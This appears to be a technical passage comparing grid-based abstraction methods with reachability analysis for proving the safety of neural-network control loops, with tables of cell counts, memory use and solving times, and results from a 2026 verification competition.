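One experiment comes close to changing only the state dimension n. A fixed controller, stored as a look-up table, regulates the temperature in two, three or four rooms, with one state variable per room. The grid has 12 intervals per axis and the horizon is 15 steps. The run times cover both building and solving, on one processor core.

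| Rooms | Cells | Gap, IMDP | Gap, set-valued | Memory, IMDP | Memory, set-valued | Time, IMDP | Time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.06 MB | 0.03 MB | 0.07 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 1,728 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 4 MB | 4 MB | 2 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 20,736 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 200 MB | 544 MB | 111 s | 444 s |

With an IMDP, the gap more than doubles with each added room, even though the resolution is constant. In simulations from 100 randomly chosen cells, practically every run stayed safe, so almost all of the gap comes from looseness in the model. Keeping the same accuracy therefore requires more intervals per axis as n grows. If the gap shrinks as 1/κ, bringing the four-room gap back to 0.031 would take about 58 intervals per axis, or 11 million cells.

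The set-valued model has a gap of 0.021 with the original 20,736 cells, but its memory use grows by a factor of about 135 per added room, compared with 50 to 70 for the IMDP. Part of that growth comes from the number of noise pieces, which rose from 17 to 257 as rooms were added.

Another experiment kept 27,000 cells for a three-variable unicycle and raised the number of noise pieces from 37 to 101. The IMDP's gap fell from 0.885 to 0.497 and the set-valued model's from 0.558 to 0.260. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't always mean the cells are too large. The set-valued model took 28 minutes with 101 pieces, about twice as long as the IMDP. A more general model with intervals for groups of cells was looser than the set-valued one and exceeded the six-hour limit.

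None of the systems in this study contains a neural network. The method needs only a box around the next states. Network verification tools can compute one, but a loose box would add cells to every noise piece.

### Compressed tables and shorter action lists

Storing the transitions in a different form can also save memory. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, trained small neural networks to reproduce the transition table of a finite model with bounded disturbances and no probabilities. Given a cell and an action, a network returns the centre and size of the box of next states. After training, the program compares the network with the table for every cell-action pair, finds the largest error, and enlarges every box by that amount. The compressed model therefore contains every transition in the table, plus some spurious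 ones. For a car with five variables, the errors were about 0.02 per axis, a tenth of a cell width.

| System | Pairs of cell and action | Table | Networks | Compression time | Design time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2 variables | 0.81 million | 78 MB | 0.5 MB | 69 min | 9 min |
| Car, 3 variables | 0.45 million | 135 MB | 0.5 MB | 65 min | 15 min |
| Car, 4 variables | 5.0 million | 5.6 GB | 0.5 MB | 7.4 h | 21 min |
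| Car, 5 variables | 30.7 million | 364 GB | 0.5 MB | 50 h | 5.2 h |

The networks take 488 kB for every system, regardless of n. The program still has to compute the whole table, store it on disk and read it repeatedly during training. Compression took between 1.4 and 2.4 hours per million pairs, so its time grows with the number of cells, as does the time to build the table. Without compression, the table for the five-variable car would not have fitted into the machine's 100 GB of memory.

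The number of actions is also a factor in every count. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, train a neural network to control the system, then let the grid-based program consider only actions close to the network's choice in each cell, leaving the grid unchanged. They report speedups of more than 50-fold, and in some cases 100-fold, on high-dimensional systems. The method doesn't help with checking a trained controller, because such a controller already picks one action in most cells.

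### Time as the next limit

With product-form storage, computation time becomes the limit before memory does. In the cart-pole and linear runs, the solver processed between 1.3 and 3.2 billion pairs of starting and target cells per second. The number of pairs is κ²ⁿ, which has the same exponent as flat storage. The table applies these rates to ten steps and a single action, with 20 intervals per axis.

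| n | Cells | Memory | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.2 GB | 1 to 3 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 5 GB | 9 to 21 hours |
| 6 | 64 million | 123 GB | 5 to 12 months |

Each extra variable multiplies the time by 400, so a computer 100 times as fast could not handle even one more variable in the same time. Skipping zero probabilities would help much more when the noise is narrow. If the next state can reach only 5 of the 20 intervals on each axis, the six-variable model has about 4,000 times fewer pairs to process, and solving it would take one or two hours. Nazeri and colleagues store their product-form models in this sparse way, but they report no solving times.

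Bounding the network would then take longest. At the cart-pole run's 0.6 milliseconds per cell and action, 64 million cells would take about 11 hours. Six variables at 20 intervals per axis therefore look feasible on a large machine if the noise is independent and narrow, although none of these studies attempts it. Seven variables would take nine days to build, and doubling the intervals per axis for six variables would take about a month. Whether 20 intervals are enough depends on the system. The linear systems needed only 8, but verification with 20 to 24 proved almost nothing about the neural cart-pole model on its very wide region.

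## A comparison with methods that do not cover the whole state space

The difficulty of a grid-based proof for a neural control loop depends on the network, the physics and the size of the state space. Reachability analysis involves the same kinds of network and physics, but it follows one set of starting states instead of filling the space with cells. If it can handle far more than five variables, then covering the space probably accounts for much of the limit on how many variables a grid-based proof can handle.

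Reachability analysis begins with a set of starting states, usually a small box. A program computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from there in one step, then repeats the computation on each new set for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets touches an unsafe region, the loop is safe for that many steps from every starting state. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that this answer carries no information, much like a failed check on a noise-free finite model.

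The program stores one set per step, and if that set is a box in 12 variables, it takes 24 numbers. A grid with 20 intervals on each of 12 axes has about 4 quadrillion cells, and storing one bit per cell would take 512 TB.

### Twelve variables and more

The 2023 study by Tian and colleagues includes a quadrotor with 12 state variables: three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The task is to climb above an altitude of 0.6. The start set is 0.05 wide in each position and velocity, and the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The program followed this set for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. Two other reachability tools, Polar and Verisig 2.0, each completed only two steps of the task within a two-hour limit, using an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 64 units.

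The network hardly matters in the successful proof. The controller applies one linear function per cell, as in the study's other tasks. Tian and colleagues started with a single cell and added more only until the controller earned enough reward. The quadrotor needed only one cell, so its controller is presumably a single linear function, with 13 coefficients for each of three control outputs, or 39 in all. The proof shows that a program can follow 12 variables of nonlinear physics, but it provides little evidence about general networks.

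Proofs for ordinary networks now exist as well. In the 2026 round of the yearly competition, Sasaki and colleagues report on a quadrotor whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 units. The positions and velocities start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, a range 16 times as wide on each axis as in the 2023 study. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds (50 steps). On the same hardware, the tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, while JuliaReach succeeded only with a set of starting states 100 times narrower on each axis.

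CORA describes each set as a polynomial zonotope, the image of a box under a polynomial map. The state variables are all functions of the same box coordinates, so the description keeps dependencies between them that a plain box loses, such as the one between position and velocity in the mountain car.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) goes up to 40 variables, for a planar arm with ten joints. The joint velocities are initially uncertain by ±0.1 radians per second, and the program follows the arm for 100 steps, or one second. Ten angles and ten velocities describe such an arm completely, so about half of the 40 variables are probably redundant. The computed sets were noticeably loose until the program split them.

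The state dimension is a poor guide to which problems these tools find hard. The table shows four tasks from the 2026 competition.

| Task | n | Steps | Start set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 20 and 1 wide in position, 0.2 in speed | proved by four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 0.8 wide on six axes | proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 0.1 or 0.2 wide on each axis | proved by CORA in 227 s, for a set 40% as wide |
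| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 36 wide in position, 0.56 in velocity | no proof for the full set |

The two hardest tasks, cart-pole and docking, have only four variables, while the six-variable cruise control task took at most about three seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts so often, and each control step can make the sets looser. They attribute docking's difficulty to its safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

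### How the sets lose precision

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) explain in *OVERT* that long horizons are hard because of the wrapping effect. A program that computes a new enclosure of the reachable set at each step also encloses the error from all earlier steps, so the over-approximation compounds.

Suppose a control loop rotates the state by 45° around the origin at each step, and the program encloses each set of states in an axis-aligned square. To contain the rotated square, the next one must be √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed set is 16 times as wide.

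Splitting the start set reduces the error, because each piece's error is proportional to its width. With 15 pieces per axis, the 225 final squares together are only twice as wide as the true set. But a system with three such rotations side by side has six variables, so the same accuracy takes 15⁶ pieces, or about 11 million. Sidrane and colleagues note more generally that splitting the start set along each dimension scales poorly with the number of state variables.

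A grid in effect splits the set again after every step. In the rotation example, this limits the added error to about one cell width per step, whereas without splitting, each step multiplies the width of the whole set by √2. However, the grid needs cells everywhere the set might go.

Zonotopes can turn with the set, so CORA would lose nothing in this example. But they cannot match the output of a sigmoid network exactly, and tools still have to split some start sets. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,400 pieces (35 × 40) for NNV on the two-variable pendulum and only 12 for JuliaReach. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split each position into eight intervals and one velocity into two, and left the other eight axes whole, which made 1,024 pieces. Splitting all six axes of the start set into eight intervals each would have made 262,144 pieces,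 and at the same 3.4 seconds per piece the run would have taken ten days instead of an hour.

The exponent is therefore the number of axes that need splitting. For the quadrotor this was four, whereas a grid has to divide all 12. The number of pieces also depends on the controller. In a four-variable navigation task, CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for a network with standard training and 25 for one trained to tolerate small changes in its input.

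Sidrane and colleagues avoid much of the wrapping by not enclosing the set at every step. They replace each nonlinear function in the physics with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, then write several time steps of the loop as one mixed-integer problem. A solver then looks for a run that reaches an unsafe state. The formulas keep the connection between the first state and the last, and their explicit dependence on n is at most linear. But each time step adds another copy of the network's on-off neurons. Verifying even one ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

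Better approximations can also reduce the need for splitting. Most tools replace a curved function with a Taylor polynomial, which is accurate near the centre of the set. Xie and Alanwar prove that, for functions such as the sigmoid, no Taylor polynomial works beyond a certain width, however high its degree. Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval, have no such limit. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, bounds based on a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 were 30 million times as wide as the true range, compared with 1.3 times for Chebyshev bounds of the same degree.

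These methods do not remove the problem entirely. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still lists the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in computation with n, as a weakness of reachability analysis, and tries to reduce it by combining a forward search from the start set with a backward search.

### What a proof from one start set leaves out

The quadrotor proof covers very few of the quadrotor's possible states. All the angles start at exactly zero, so the guarantee does not cover a quadrotor that starts with a one-degree tilt. Because six of the 12 variables each start at a single value, no finite number of such proofs could cover even a small region of the state space.

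Start sets with some width on every axis could cover a region, but a region four start sets wide on each of the 12 axes would need 4¹², or about 17 million of them. Even if every proof succeeded and took 33 seconds, as CORA's did, the computation would take about 18 years.

Julian and Kochenderfer's grid proof for the vertical collision avoidance system took 175 processor-hours. The competition includes a version of the system with the same network design, and JuliaReach needed about 0.02 seconds or less for each of its proofs. Each of these covers altitude differences within a band four feet wide, a single climb rate, ten seconds and one pilot response to each advisory, whereas the grid proof covers the full range of altitude differences and climb rates, 40 seconds and a range of pilot responses. Because the proofs differ in both coverage and safety conditions, the times do not measure the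 relative efficiency of the two methods.

The fixed number of steps is a separate restriction. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which develops a splitting method for these systems, defines the problem with a start set and a time horizon. The quadrotor proof covers only the first five seconds. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove safety for all time, but only once the sets stop growing, as when Bacci and colleagues found a new set that fell inside the earlier ones. Grids do not always give guarantees for all time either, and the horizons in Bacci and Parker's probabilistic study were only six or seven steps.

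Some forms of reachability analysis do cover the whole state space. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a controller can keep a system safe whatever a disturbance does. The traditional algorithm solves an equation on a grid, and its computational cost grows exponentially with the state dimension n. Newer versions train a neural network to represent the solution and scale to higher dimensions, but an approximate solution is not by itself a proof of safety.

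This supports the view that covering the whole state space takes a lot of computation, since the computation again grows exponentially when a method must cover every state, even without a network to verify. The quadrotor result also supports this view, because analyzing a 12-variable loop with an ordinary network took half a minute for a single start set. The evidence is still indirect, because the two methods solve different problems and no study has run both on the same system with the same property.

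### Why fewer researchers use grids

The 2026 survey says that discrete abstraction has attracted less attention than methods that scale better, because of the burden of assuming a faithful discrete model and the abstractions' tendency towards "combinatorial explosions in complexity". It also describes a wider trend away from discrete abstraction for both designing and checking controllers.

The first reason barely distinguishes the two methods, because reachability analysis also needs an accurate model. The survey calls the reliance on highly accurate, deterministic models a fundamental limit of set-based reachability, and says that most of the method's successes are on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The remaining reason, the explosion in size, is consistent with the cell counts.

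The survey describes where researchers have put their effort, but it does not measure how far grids could go. The published grid cases may be small partly because grid methods have received less effort. Reachability tools have had eight rounds of a shared competition in which to improve, and between 2025 and 2026 new software libraries cut JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

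Grids can also be used to check properties that cannot be established by following a set of states for five seconds. In one of the survey's examples, a robot in an office building must keep visiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and go to the break room at least once. A model checker can test all of these requirements on a finite model. The survey places reachability analysis in a narrower class, mainly tasks of reaching one region while avoiding another. It also mentions a 2023 extension by Hashemi and colleagues to richer timed properties, which builds a network that maps each starting state to a score for how well the resulting run satisfies the property.

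Under Gaussian noise, the set of all possible next states is the whole space. Reachability analysis then needs a probabilistic version, for example one that tracks a set containing the state with high probability, whereas an IMDP handles such noise directly.
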